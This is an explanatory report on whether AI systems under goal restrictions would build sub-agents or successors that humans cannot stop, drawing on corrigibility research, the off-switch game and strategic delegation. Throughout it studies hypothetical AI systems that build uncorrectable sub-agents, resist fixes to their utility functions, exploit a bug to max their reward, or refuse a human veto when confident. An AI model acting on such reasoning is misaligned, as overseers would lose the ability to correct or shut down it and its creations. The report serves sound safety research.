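# Whether goal-restricted AI systems would create sub-agents with their own wills

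## What the question asks

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. It may book a trip, run a warehouse or, in cases theorists imagine, manage projects too large for any one person to follow. It can write a program, start a copy of itself or pass part of the job to another AI system, and any of these may also choose actions. A sub-agent is an agent that an AI system builds or starts to do part of its work. A successor is an agent that an AI system builds to take over from it, including a modified version of itself. Some commercial software already contains orchestrators, AI systems that split a task, assign the parts to sub-agents and collect the results.

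Researchers have proposed many ways to restrict AI systems, such as making them want only what humans value, work within fixed limits, or accept correction. In this report, "goal-restricted" describes any system restricted in such a way. The question has two parts: whether a goal-restricted system would still build agents that pursue goals of their own, and whether its restrictions would bind the agents it builds. The answers can differ, because a sub-agent can serve its builder faithfully and still ignore every human who tries to stop it.

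The sub-agents in this question are separate systems that an AI creates and puts to work. Some writers instead use "subagent" for a part of a single system. The essay *Why Subagents?*, for example, represents one system's preferences as the decisions of a committee in which every member has a veto.

### Goals, and goals of one's own

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it serves another goal. Humans, for example, usually value their own survival for itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a designer could build an AI system that doesn't value survival in this way, but that the system would still have a reason to keep operating if its goal extended into the future, because it could then do more to achieve that goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he adds that an intelligent agent will routinely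 change its instrumental goals as it learns, but has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged.

Theorists often describe an agent's final goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and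 going left has 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

The mouse's final goal is cheese, and its position on the ice is only instrumental. Kenton and colleagues turn that intuition into an experiment. If the mouse learns that its position no longer affects whether it eats, it will stop adjusting its choices to how slippery the ice is. Its responses to the location of the cheese don't depend on a further link of this kind, because the mouse doesn't want the cheese as a means to anything else.

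The same experiment tests whether a sub-agent has a will of its own. Suppose an AI system builds a sub-agent to bring about some result because the result serves the system's goal. Later the result stops serving that goal, and the sub-agent knows this. If the sub-agent stops, or turns to something more useful, it was pursuing the result only as a means to the system's goal. If it keeps working for the result, it has an independent goal, meaning one that it keeps pursuing when doing so no longer serves its maker's goal.

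The experiment requires that the sub-agent has heard the news, because otherwise it might carry on out of ignorance. A pump that somebody forgot to switch off also carries on, but it has no goal that could be independent, because it does not adjust its behaviour to get water anywhere. Nor does a sub-agent gain a will of its own by thinking up intermediate steps, which it must be free to do if it is to be of much use to the AI system that created it. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, observes that a user may set an agent's ultimate goal but must leave the agent to find the sub-goals and the means, since the purpose of having an agent is to spare people that work.

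Some writers set a much stricter standard for a will than this. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its target from an outside agent. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, goes further, arguing that only a self-producing system is a true agent, that its one final goal is its own existence, and that any other machine has only its programmers' goals. He also says that the argument that a machine with a task would protect itself assumes, without stating it, that the machine has been instructed to let nothing obstruct the task.

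An expected utility maximiser already has this step, because its instruction is to choose whatever scores highest. Bruiger also accepts that a chess computer ordered to improve its play by taking over the internet or making endless copies of itself could cause a catastrophe. He would blame the humans who gave the order. That is a reasonable view about blame, but the copies would carry on whoever was to blame, and the weaker sense of "a will of its own" is enough to ask whether they would.

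### Three kinds of restriction

An AI system's principal is the person or group that it acts for and that may correct it. A principal can restrict what the system wants, limit the means it may use, or require it to accept correction. A system can have any one of these restrictions without the others.

A restriction on what the system wants limits the content of its final goal. In the most ambitious version, the system values only what humans value, but that alone does not make it easy to stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent that maximises the inner satisfaction of all humans, and whose programmers expect to steer it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would also be likely to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

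A restriction on means limits how the system may pursue its goal without changing the goal itself. The designer can cap the system's computing time, energy use or total effect on the world, or confine it to a sealed computer where it can only answer questions. The wording of such a restriction matters because a cap on the system's own computing may not cover the computing its sub-agents do.

The duty to accept correction has its own name. Soares and Fallenstein, with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set out at least four requirements:

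1. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. It may therefore create new agents only if those agents are also corrigible.

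The clause about new agents requires them to meet the whole definition of corrigibility, including the clause itself. An agent that satisfies this is recursively corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and builds only agents that are themselves recursively corrigible. Without the clause, an AI system could meet the other requirements and let its programmers switch it off, but leave behind sub-agents that nobody can switch off. Soares and colleagues then examine a well-known design for making an agent accept shutdown, and prove that it gives the agent no reason to make the agents it builds accept shutdown too.

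### Loyalty and openness to correction

In one example, an AI system manages a building site and writes the new software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when the principal presses a shutdown button, or save some trouble by leaving that feature out.

The machine software can have either of two properties without the other. It is loyal if it works only towards the managing AI's goal, and it is open to correction if the principal can stop or change it. In the table, the AI's goal is an office block on a particular plot.

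| | Halts safely when the principal presses the button | Ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| **Loyal to the managing AI** | The crane software lifts steel for as long as the plan calls for steel. When the principal stops the project, the cranes lower their loads and stand still. | The crane software follows the same plan just as well. When the principal stops the project, the cranes go on building the office block. |
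| **Has an independent goal** | The excavator software has come to treat moving earth as an end in itself. It digs on after the foundations are deep enough, until the principal presses the button. | The excavator software digs on after the foundations are deep enough, and after the principal presses the button. |

Somebody watching the site would notice the runaway excavator fairly soon. The cranes in the upper right-hand cell are harder to spot, because they behave exactly like the cranes beside them in the table until the principal wants to stop. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers' first statement of the goal is rough and may be wrong. If it is wrong, loyal machines will faithfully carry out the error, and switching off the managing AI will not stop them.

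Even with a shutdown button, it isn't obvious what being "open to correction" requires. Soares and colleagues ask whether the AI should stop controlling its machinery as soon as the signal arrives, which could endanger people nearby, or first dismantle what it has begun to build, which would require parts of it to stay active for hours or days. A person has to specify in advance what counts as a safe halt for each machine.

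Control by the maker is a separate question, because the managing AI might still be able to redirect every crane when no human can. In the 2015 post *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong suggests testing whether a maker still controls its sub-agent by asking how much changing the *maker's* utility function would affect the future. The effect is large if the maker is still in control and small if it is not. If the managing AI still controls the cranes, a principal who can correct it can redirect them through it, but only while it is running.

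A sub-agent that shares its maker's goal but cannot be corrected can also stop being loyal without changing at all, because its maker's goal may change. Suppose the principal corrects the managing AI, so that its goal is now to build a clinic instead of offices. Crane software that pursued the old plan for its own sake, and that nobody can update, was loyal before the correction but now counts as having an independent goal. Armstrong identified the root of this problem in another post, *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), which remarks that a corrigible agent has no present desire to create sub-agents that would obey its *future* preferences.

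### What counts as a sub-agent

Sub-agents are easy to identify on the building site but not elsewhere, and Armstrong thinks defining them is close to impossible. He asks whether the term covers a corporation the AI sets up, an employee it hires, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Water running through a pile of rocks could be a work of art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through the population and changes what people do might make everyone a sub-agent.

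His best candidate for a definition is a reactive intelligence with the ability to plan. If something keeps preventing events that would normally have a large effect, such as a meteor hitting Earth, a planner is probably at work. But he doubts that the definition would work against an AI trying to get around it, because the AI could program its sub-agents not to be reactive in whatever way the definition specified.

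In the earlier post on detection, Armstrong tried looking for importance instead. He asked which part of the world at a given moment would be most valuable to know about, or to change, if one wanted to predict or alter the future. If a superintelligent AI has just started up, that part is the AI. A reader fairly replied that this defines powerful things, and Armstrong had already conceded as much by noting that anything the method wrongly picks out must also matter a great deal. The method would miss a small sub-agent that stubbornly pursues a goal.

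Kenton and colleagues define agents more exactly, as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price is an agent under this definition. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider. To test a system, an experimenter changes how one part of the world works, holds everything else fixed, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether its policy responds. The experimenter then cuts off the decision's effects. If the response disappears, the system was adapting for the sake of those effects.

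This definition settles several of Armstrong's cases. The employee counts as an agent, since people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, and so does the corporation. The wet rocks don't count unless they are computing something that would come out differently in a different world. The definition also allows final goals to be separated from instrumental ones by experiment, as the mouse showed, and the test for an independent goal depends on that. Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, have since based their definition of agency in AI systems on an account by Kenton's group, while warning that AI researchers require much less of an agent than researchers who study human behaviour do.

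Designed things are a harder case. A thermostat will not adapt if an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. Crane software that follows fixed rules would then be only part of the AI that wrote it, not a sub-agent, even though it would keep lifting steel after the principal had switched the AI off.

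A second difficulty is that the method tells agents apart by their utilities, so it fails when two agents have the same one. Kenton and colleagues show this with an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The human and the robot have the same utility, so the algorithm identifies them as a single agent that makes all the decisions. Kenton and colleagues consider this a fault and hope to fix it. Until it is fixed, the method will identify a perfectly loyal sub-agent as part of its maker and won't show whether a human could stop the sub-agent separately.

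The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the description is. In a common design for learning systems, an actor chooses actions guided by a critic, which tries to predict rewards accurately. Kenton and colleagues accept both a detailed description of this system as two agents with different utilities and a coarser one as a single agent pursuing reward. Armstrong's thousand pieces of code are probably also one agent or many, depending on which variables the analyst puts in the model. Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, commented on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022) that he doubted there is an objective answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Tom Everitt, one of its authors, replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution much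 as a thermostat does from its designers, and said he hoped to work out a notion of "proper agents" that are agentic in themselves.

Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is general. In their view, calling a system an agent requires first choosing where its boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

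Whichever side is right, uncertainty about what counts as an agent is a serious problem for anyone who wants to forbid an AI system to build sub-agents. Soares and colleagues consider adding penalties to a utility function, including one for constructing new agents without shutdown buttons, and find the approach generally unsatisfactory. They argue that a penalty for deception merely gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. A penalty for building agents would create the same incentive, and "agent" is even harder to define than "deception". The test for an independent goal is less vulnerable to this problem, since one can apply it to a crane program, a company or a hired contractor without first settling which of them is an agent in its own right.

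## Why an agent usually gives its sub-agents its own goals, and when it gains by not doing so

An agent that builds a sub-agent has to choose a goal for it. The builder can judge the options only by its own current goal, and by that standard a sub-agent with a different goal will usually do worse. Theorists first developed this argument for agents that consider changing themselves.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that almost all self-improving AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, he imagines a malicious arsonist suggesting to an agent that loves books that it should want to burn them. If it agreed, it would spend its future working against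 everything it now wants. Omohundro thinks an agent will be wary even of ordinary upgrades for this reason. A faster algorithm would help it permanently, but the harm would also be permanent if the upgrade slightly changed its goal.

Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity, and his version is easier to extend to other agents. A software agent can copy itself exactly or move to a different body, so it may have little reason to care whether one particular program keeps running, but it does have a reason to care whether something keeps pursuing its final goals. Bostrom suggests that for such agents the continuity of goals is a key part of survival. A sub-agent with the same goal is then nearly as good as the agent's own future self, while creating one with a different goal is almost as bad as letting the arsonist persuade that future self.

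### The argument in one line

Suppose a maker has the utility function U and can give its sub-agent either U or some other goal, G. The sub-agent will choose whichever available plan does best by its own goal. The maker compares the results by U:

U(plan that is best by U) ≥ U(plan that is best by G)

No plan can score higher by the maker's goal U than the plan that is best by U, so the maker never gains by giving its sub-agent a different goal G. It loses nothing if the same plan is best by both goals. For example, when the only job is to lift steel, crane software with the goal of finishing an office block will behave the same as crane software with the goal of lifting steel.

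The comparison holds only if both sub-agents have the same skill, information and available plans, and cost the same to build. A plan must also have the same results whichever goal led to it. This condition fails if other people or machines can see the sub-agent's goal and react to it.

The maker has to reason correctly, too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they studied. At each time step in their model, the agent acts, observes what happens and receives a utility between 0 and 1. Each step's utility is discounted by a constant factor γ relative to the step before. Every action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use next. The agent can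 make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do, but a proof that such an agent won't modify itself also covers agents with fewer opportunities to do so.

In one example, an agent's designer wants it to win at chess through a text interface. The agent finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It exploits the bug, because its total score becomes 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest score possible. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10. It no longer has any reason to play good chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score.
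- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident, with bad results.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how a modified self would behave. It leaves the bug alone, because a self that is content with every move would win fewer games.

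Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem is stronger because it covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random.

These theorems are about an agent that changes itself. They carry over fairly directly to a successor that takes over all of its maker's decisions, because the model doesn't depend on which machine runs the next policy. The model doesn't cover sub-agents that work beside their maker, but the two ways of going wrong have obvious counterparts there. If a maker judged its sub-agents by their own satisfaction, it would build sub-agents that are satisfied with anything. If it didn't realise that a sub-agent's goal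 affects its behaviour, it wouldn't care which goal the sub-agent had.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Even then, the theorem covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a policy it adopts may lead to bad actions in other situations. An agent with mistaken beliefs about the world could therefore build a successor that appears to pursue the agent's goals in every situation the agent expects, but fails to do so in an unexpected one.

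### Which restrictions the goal protects

The realistic agent preserves its goal, whether or not its designers gave it the right one. Everitt and colleagues say that the agent will resist if the designers want to fix a mistake in its utility function. They add that if the designers let the utility function change as the agent learns about human values, the agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. If the designers make it explore, by sometimes trying actions that look unpromising to find out more, it may modify itself to stop, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

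The same reasoning applies when a goal-restricted system designs a successor. The system has a reason to build in a restriction that is part of its goal, and a reason to leave out one that designers added from outside if it gets in the way of that goal. So the tendency of agents to pass on their goals is reassuring only about restrictions that designers have managed to put into the goal.

The successor's goal doesn't have to be identical, either. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that a successor with a different reward function scores lower only if it would act differently, and his simulated factory agent was indifferent to changes that left its production the same. An agent might therefore let the wording of its goal drift as long as it calculates that the drift makes no practical difference, which is harmless if the calculation is right.

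### Why a maker would want to be able to stop its sub-agents

Holtman gives another reason to expect obedient sub-agents. An AI system in an unpredictable environment doesn't know exactly which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it can expect to do better with sub-agents it can easily stop and redirect. He raises the point because of a gap in his own design. In his example, an AI runs a car factory and must stop making petrol cars when people press a button. After the button press, its reward function penalises new petrol cars, but only complete ones. If the AI has set up a sub-agent to make petrol *engines*, nothing in the reward function requires that sub-agent to have a stop function.

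Suppose that crane software with one fixed job on the building site is worth 10 to the managing AI if the plans stay the same and nothing if they change. Software that the AI can redirect is worth 10 in both cases, minus 1 for the extra work of writing it. If the chance of a change is 30 per cent, the fixed software has an expected value of 7 and the redirectable software 9. The AI would do better with the fixed software only if the chance of a change were below 10 per cent.

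The argument therefore depends on how uncertain the AI is and how burdensome the control feature is. An AI may leave the feature out if its plan is settled, or if it sends a sub-agent too far away for signals to arrive in time. Holtman says informally that the incentive can be expected in most situations, then assumes it is strong enough when he sets out to prove his design corrigible. He also welcomes additional safety layers that would strengthen the incentive.

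Even where the incentive is strong, it leaves control with the AI rather than with humans. The AI is preparing for changes of plan that it will make itself, for the sake of the same final goal. If the principal could also redirect the cranes, the cranes might build something the AI doesn't want, and an agent that guards its goal has a reason to avoid that. An AI could therefore follow Holtman's reasoning and still build cranes that obey only its own signals.

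### Narrow goals, and goals that someone pays for

The most common exception to goal preservation is probably when giving a sub-agent the full goal would waste resources. The managing AI's full goal may cover the budget, the neighbours' safety, the look of the building and what to do if the client goes bankrupt. Software that lifts beams needs very little of this. Omohundro and Bostrom both note that an agent may discard part of its own utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely to matter, although Omohundro doubts that this will happen often.

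An agent should leave out part of its goal much more often when it makes sub-agents, because it keeps the full goal itself and may build thousands of sub-agents for small tasks. With each one, it saves the resources needed to include that part. It gains by leaving the part out whenever this saving is greater than the chance that the part will matter multiplied by the loss if it does.

A sub-agent with a narrow goal may well have an independent goal in the sense used here. If the beam software learns that the client has cancelled the top floor but keeps lifting beams to it, it is no longer serving its maker. A maker that expects this has Holtman's reason to include a stop signal, and a narrow goal with a stop signal may take fewer resources to provide than the full goal and work almost as well. The problem remains if the maker provides neither the full goal nor a stop signal, or if it is no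 longer running to send the signal.

An agent may also accept a changed goal because somebody else wants the change and can pay for it or force it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the example of a system that has become very poor and agrees to promote a marketer's products for money. A system that has lost a war will prefer a settlement that preserves some of its original goals to complete destruction. Holtman's simulated factory agent agreed to install a successor without one of its safety features once an outsider offered it enough extra cars. In all these cases the agent still judges by its present goal, and it gives up part of that goal because it expects to lose more by refusing.

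The same bargain could produce a sub-agent that serves two parties. Suppose the managing AI needs a neighbour's land for its cranes, and the neighbour will lend it only if the crane software also gives priority to the neighbour's deliveries. The AI might then build software with a final goal that the AI itself doesn't share. It would have to weigh the use of the land against the delays, as a human site manager would.

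### Gaining by being unable to back down

Some exceptions arise because a different goal changes what other agents do. Omohundro credits one of these to Carl Shulman. An agent may gain by adding to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then showing the new function to a possible attacker. This makes the threat of retaliation credible and gives the attacker a reason to hold back. The attacker might otherwise expect no retaliation, since retaliating after the harm is done would only add to the agent's losses.

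Promises work the same way. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it to do its part. It could solve this by adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments and letting others verify that it has this goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend the point to bargaining, threats and resistance to blackmail, and add that others must be able to observe the utility function at least partly. They suggest that AI systems in fierce competition might converge on nearly the same utility function, the one that best influences other agents. If this conjecture is right, an agent's rivals would strongly influence the goals it ends up with.

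An agent that changes its own goal will act on the new goal in everything it does. If it instead builds a sub-agent with the new goal, it can confine the change to one negotiation or one market. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers described it in 1985 for companies that separate ownership from management. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), found that when managers know one another's incentives, owners who want maximum profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise profit.

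A small example shows why. Two firms, A and B, sell the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each firm wants to maximize its own profit, its best output is half the difference between 12 and the other firm's output. Both firms meet this condition only when each produces 4, which makes the price 4 and earns each firm 16.

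Now the owner of A appoints a manager who cares about profit but also values each unit sold at 3, and B can see this. The manager acts as if each unit sold for 3 more than it does, so the manager's best output is half the difference between 15 and B's output. B still follows its old rule. Both rules hold when A produces 6 and B produces 3. The price falls to 3, but A sells so much more that its owner earns 18 before paying the manager. B earns 9.

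| Who appoints a manager with a bonus | Outputs of A and B | Price | Profits of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| A's owner, with a bonus of 3 that B can see | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| A's owner, with a bonus of 3 that B doesn't know about | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 and 10 |
| Both owners, each seeing the other's bonus | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

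A's owner gains only because B cuts back in response to the manager's bonus. If B doesn't know about the bonus, it goes on producing 4, the manager overproduces, and the owner earns just 13.75.

The manager also has an independent goal by the test for sub-agents. Once B has settled on an output of 3, A's owner would earn most by cutting A's output to 4.5, which would raise the price to 4.5 and A's profit to 20.25. A manager who shared the owner's goal would make the cut. This manager keeps producing 6, and the plan works only if the owner cannot interfere. If B expected the owner to step in, it would have no reason to cut back, and both firms would return to producing 4. Being able to redirect the sub-agent, which Holtman expects makers to want, would reduce this maker's profit by 2.

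None of this contradicts the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. The world can respond to its actions but not directly to its goals. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable if nobody can look inside the agent. The assumption fails in the market example, where B sees the manager's goal and changes its output before the manager has sold anything.

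B's owner can also offer its manager a bonus. If A's manager has a bonus of b, the best bonus for B's manager is (12 − b)/4. This gives 3 when A's owner offers no bonus. When both owners offer 2.4, neither can do better by changing only their own bonus. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, much less than the 16 it would earn if neither owner offered a bonus. But an owner who dropped the bonus while the other kept it would earn only 10.24.

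The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of competition. When firms with similar but not identical products compete by setting prices, Fershtman and Judd find that owners reward managers for less than the full profit from an extra sale, which makes them less aggressive. Sklivas (1987) also finds that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they choose quantities and more like colluding firms when they choose prices. Fershtman and Judd find that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are uncertain about costs. An AI system that expected to gain from a committed sub-agent would need to know quite a lot about its rival to choose which false goal to give the sub-agent.

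The commitment might not require an agent. A simple machine that always produced 6 would affect B the same way as the eager manager, if B could see it and nobody could switch it off. A sub-agent with a goal becomes more useful when the maker can't predict what will happen, because it can adapt its actions while staying committed to the goal. The example therefore shows that commitment can benefit the maker, but it is weaker evidence for making that commitment through something with its own will.

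### Could an AI that serves human values face such a case?

The example works only if the rival can see the sub-agent's goal, believes it is genuine and has time to react. The maker must be unable to undo the commitment, and the rival must not have already made its own. AI systems might meet some of these conditions more easily than companies, since a program can show its code to a rival. The rival would still have to check that this code is the code actually running and that the maker has kept no hidden way to overrule it.

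The maker must also want to win at the rival's expense, which an AI that valued everybody's interests often would not. When A's owner appoints the eager manager, the two firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27, which an AI that cared equally about both owners would count as a loss. If the AI also cared about the customers, it would welcome the lower price, but then it would want A to produce more anyway and would not need a manager with a different goal.

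An AI again has a motive to give a sub-agent different goals from its own when it acts for one principal against others, or when it faces someone whose aims it has good reason to frustrate. Suppose criminals regularly threaten to shut down hospitals unless they are paid, and an AI that wants only what humans value manages the hospitals' money. It could hand the money to a sub-agent that will never pay a ransom. If the criminals can see this and believe it, they have nothing to gain from an attack. If they attack anyway, the sub-agent will let patients suffer when paying would have saved them, and the AI may then wish it had never built the sub-agent.

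A human with the power to overrule the sub-agent could prevent that outcome, but the criminals could then put pressure on that person. An AI could therefore still build a sub-agent that nobody can call off, even if what the AI wants is restricted. A duty to build only sub-agents that accept correction would prevent this, but would leave the hospitals less protected against blackmail. Bostrom admits that strategic considerations among powerful agents complicate his argument in ways that nobody fully understands, so it is hard to say how often an AI would find that protection worth the danger.

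## Whether an AI that wants only what humans value would build independent agents

An AI that manages a hospital's money could ask people before it built a sub-agent that nobody can call off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a design that would give it a reason to ask. His proposal is also the basis of the strongest argument that an AI restricted to human values would not build independent agents. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) lists his three principles:

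1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Under these principles, the machine wants nothing for itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell compares his proposal with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires a robot to preserve its own existence. Russell considers that law unnecessary because a machine that is useful to people already has a reason to stay in working order, and it loses that reason once people would be better off without it.

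An AI that wants only what humans value has no private goal to give a sub-agent. It has reason to pass on the goal of satisfying human preferences, since makers usually do best when their sub-agents share their goals. It should also pass on its uncertainty about what those preferences are. If the AI managing the building site gave its crane software the final goal of finishing the offices, it would fail by its own standard when people turned out to prefer a clinic. It would do better with software that also pays attention to what people want, or that somebody can stop.

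### The off-switch game

Researchers study Russell's proposal with assistance games, models in which a machine serves a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know. Uncertainty about an objective makes no difference to a machine that can never learn more about it, because the machine can act on the average of the possible objectives. But in an assistance game, the machine can learn from what the human does, including an attempt to switch it off.

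Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, reduce the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over what it might be. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
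- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if U is at least 0. The robot can therefore reason that if she switches it off, the action would have been bad for her, and if she doesn't, the action is worth doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure how much better waiting is than the best alternative:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

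Δ is the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off or the expected harm it would risk by acting without permission, whichever is smaller. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

This works only if the human's decision depends on U. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so the robot gains nothing by staying exposed to it.

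People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has a clear idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the child a way to switch the car off would be reckless. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, later worked out exactly when a robot will wait if its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

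|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

β measures the human's irrationality. It is close to 0 for somebody who nearly always chooses correctly and very large for somebody who chooses at random. If σ and β are both 1, the robot waits when it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling only σ widens that range to between −2 and 2, while doubling only β narrows it to between −0.25 and 0.25.

Designers can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that encouraging a robot to wait reduces its usefulness more sharply when it has more actions to choose from, and an AI that can build many different sub-agents has a great many actions available.

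### A veto over a sub-agent

The same reasoning applies when the action is to build a sub-agent. Suppose the sub-agent's plan is worth +10 to people with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The AI doesn't know which value is correct, but people will know when they see the plan. If they can veto the plan, they will stop it if it is bad, and the sub-agent's expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Without a veto, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

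| Probability that the plan is good | Value with a veto | Value without a veto | Gain from the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.975 | 9.75 | 9.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

Holtman argues that an AI will want sub-agents it can redirect, but this is a reason for the AI to keep control for itself, not to give it to humans. Here the AI benefits from giving humans control because they know something it doesn't.

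But a veto adds less value as the AI becomes more confident that the plan is good. If building the veto reduces the sub-agent's value by 0.5, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a bad plan is above 2.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the sub-agent is worth 9.4 with the veto, after subtracting the 0.5, and 9.7 without it.

Human error further weakens the case for the veto. If the plan has a 0.7 probability of being good, a free veto is worth having only if people decide wrongly less than about 46 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.99, that limit falls to about 2 per cent. A confident AI would therefore refuse a veto even to people who are usually right, because it would expect them to block more good plans than bad ones.

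However, a sub-agent that works for years will make many decisions. If one stop mechanism covers all of them and causes a loss of 0.5 only once, three decisions that each have a 1 per cent chance of being bad are enough to justify it, since the total gain is 0.6. The case for the stop mechanism is weaker if each decision adds its own loss, for example because the sub-agent must pause while somebody reads the plan. An AI has most reason to leave out the stop mechanism when its sub-agents make many quick decisions that it is confident about.

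### What happens when the AI has learned enough

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this dependence on uncertainty is a serious problem. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, the research centre Russell leads at Berkeley.

Arbital's example is an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be correct. On the building site, people might want offices, a clinic or a school. The AI starts on the offices, sees people heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that they want either a clinic or a school, with equal probability. Suppose a building that is half clinic and half school would be worth 4 whichever they want. If the AI shuts down, people will build what they want, though not as well as the AI could. That result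 will be worth 6, so the AI would rather shut down than build the compromise.

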